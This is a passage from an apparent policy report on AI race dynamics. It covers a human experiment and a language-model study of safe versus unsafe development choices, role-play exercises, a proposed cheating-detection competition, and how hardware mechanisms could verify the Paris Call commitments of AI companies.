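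All these incentives depend on someone knowing what each developer did. Some of the strategies copy a rival's previous move, which requires this information in every round. The 2020 model also includes a chance that others discover unsafe work, in which case the developer loses its benefit for that round. In the payoffs that Pham and colleagues use, working unsafely against a safe rival earns 2.4 a round and working safely earns 1. Leaving aside the final prize, others would have to discover unsafe work more than 58% of the time to remove this advantage. A HEM could supply the information that these incentives depend on, provided that companies accepted it.

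### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. A player also earned 1 point if both chose safe, 2 if both chose unsafe, 2.4 for choosing unsafe against a safe rival, and 0.6 for choosing safe against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

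A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser of the race always kept the points from each round.

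Table 17 calculates what each player could expect from making the same choice in every round.

**Table 17. Expected points for a player who never changes course**

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

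When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players do slightly better if they both race than if they both develop safely. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which safe development is the better choice only if the rival is likely enough to choose it too. A player should choose it if at least 68% sure that the rival will when the maximum risk is 60%, but needs to be only 3% sure when it is 90%. Based on these figures, people in the 90% group should have been far more careful.

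Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance, in a published plan, that players would choose safe more often at 90% than at 60%. But from the second round on, players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafe. The data did not support that prediction either.

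One reason may be that players could switch between safe and unsafe choices during the race. Against a rival who always chose safe, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race would win the prize at little risk. It would be worth about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%, compared with 59 for staying safe. Players in every group therefore had a strong incentive to make an occasional unsafe choice.

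Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, significantly more than players in the other groups, although one caption in the paper reverses the difference.

They then looked for other patterns, so the remaining findings are exploratory. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players who had themselves just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival (coefficient 0.61). For example, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe would have a 65% chance.

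Players who were behind were also more likely to choose unsafe. If both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was barely statistically significant and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The effect also disappeared among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves.

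The estimated effect of the rival's behaviour also depends on the method. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is just short of statistical significance. Some of the larger figure may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks, rather than one player reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

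They also compared the results with an evolutionary model of the same game. Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of that model, at its main settings, predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Real players differed far less between groups, and the model came close to their behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han added much more randomness. Real decision-makers may therefore not change course at the sharp thresholds that models predict, including the limit on *q* in Aarne and Petrie's model.

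If people do respond to a rival's last move, proof of safe conduct might encourage more of it. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring as ways to interrupt a cycle of unsafe choices. But the experiment did not test verification, because all the groups had the equivalent of perfect and nearly instant monitoring. After each round, every player saw the rival's previous choice, points, risk and progress. Players still chose the unsafe option 58% of the time. We cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have taken more or fewer risks without that information. They might have taken fewer, since seeing an unsafe move may provoke one in return.

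A test of verification would hide the rival's choices from some pairs and give others a certificate that was usually but not always right. It would also let players agree to verify and penalise breaches, which the players in this experiment could not do. They also did not face a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the winner. The players were members of the public rather than executives with a company to protect. They played for a few pounds, and 44% of them were from South Africa.

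### Language models and role-players

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 56% for the human players.

People and models behaved differently despite similar averages. People used a wide range of strategies, while most of the models kept to a few. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's choices, which were more closely related to its position in the race. Instructions made a greater difference than any of these factors. In the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take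 risks instead of very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

The study also included races between three, four and five companies, which two of the models played against copies of themselves.

**Table 18. Unsafe choices as the number of companies grows**

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
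| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding companies did not steadily increase or reduce unsafe choices. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of companies, because the payoffs changed too. Companies share a fixed benefit of 4 points each round, and each company that chooses safe development loses 1 point. If everyone chooses safe, each earns 0.33 points a round with three companies but loses 0.2 with five. If everyone chooses unsafe, each earns 1.33 with three and 0.8 with five. With more companies, each has a smaller benefit to offset the point lost to safety, which is one way extra competitors could weaken restraint among real companies.

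It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They present their results as exploratory and do not treat the models as substitutes for people. The results may be more useful for deciding how companies should instruct AI agents than for predicting how executives will behave.

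Role-playing exercises are closer to real decisions but less controlled. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game for present and future decision-makers. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would last. Players have more options than just "safe" and "unsafe", but facilitators' observations cannot isolate the effect of verification.

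A competition proposed by IFP would come closest to a direct test. Teams from AI companies, national AI institutes or other organisations would each run a small cluster of real AI chips and make mock agreements about its use. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one. The results would give an estimate of how often verification catches a skilled cheat, which none of the models or experiments can provide. They might be less informative about whether companies would want to cheat, because the prizes would give teams a reason to do so.

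### What companies have promised so far

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The antitrust complaint cites a statement from the same month in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The companies' broadest set of promises is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which are three of the five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates.

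The text calls for urgent results in verification, among other areas, but does not mention chips or compute. Table 19 lists the text's main provisions for developers, with an assessment of how a HEM could help check them.

**Table 19. Checking the Paris Call**

| Provision | What a HEM could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | That a particular model took a particular test | Whether the company was right to leave a model untested |
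| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | That a published result is genuine | Results the company did not publish |
| Have ways to shut models down, including in training and internal use | That chips stopped during a drill | Whether managers would use the switch in a crisis |
| Share timely information about serious incidents | Unusual activity on declared chips | Most incidents that nobody had thought to look for |
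| Maintain clear internal governance with independent oversight | Nothing | Everything |

Outsiders would currently have to rely mainly on the companies' own statements, evaluators the companies admit, and whistleblowers, for whom the signatory governments promise confidential channels. The promise of a shutdown mechanism is the easiest to check, because an inspector could ask for a demonstration. The promise to support evaluation is much harder to enforce, because a company can decide that a test is inappropriate.

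Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. So even if a company could verify perfectly that its rivals were keeping their promises, it would not know whether they were racing. A signatory could start a much larger training run, or cut its testing from three months to three weeks, without clearly breaking any of its promises.
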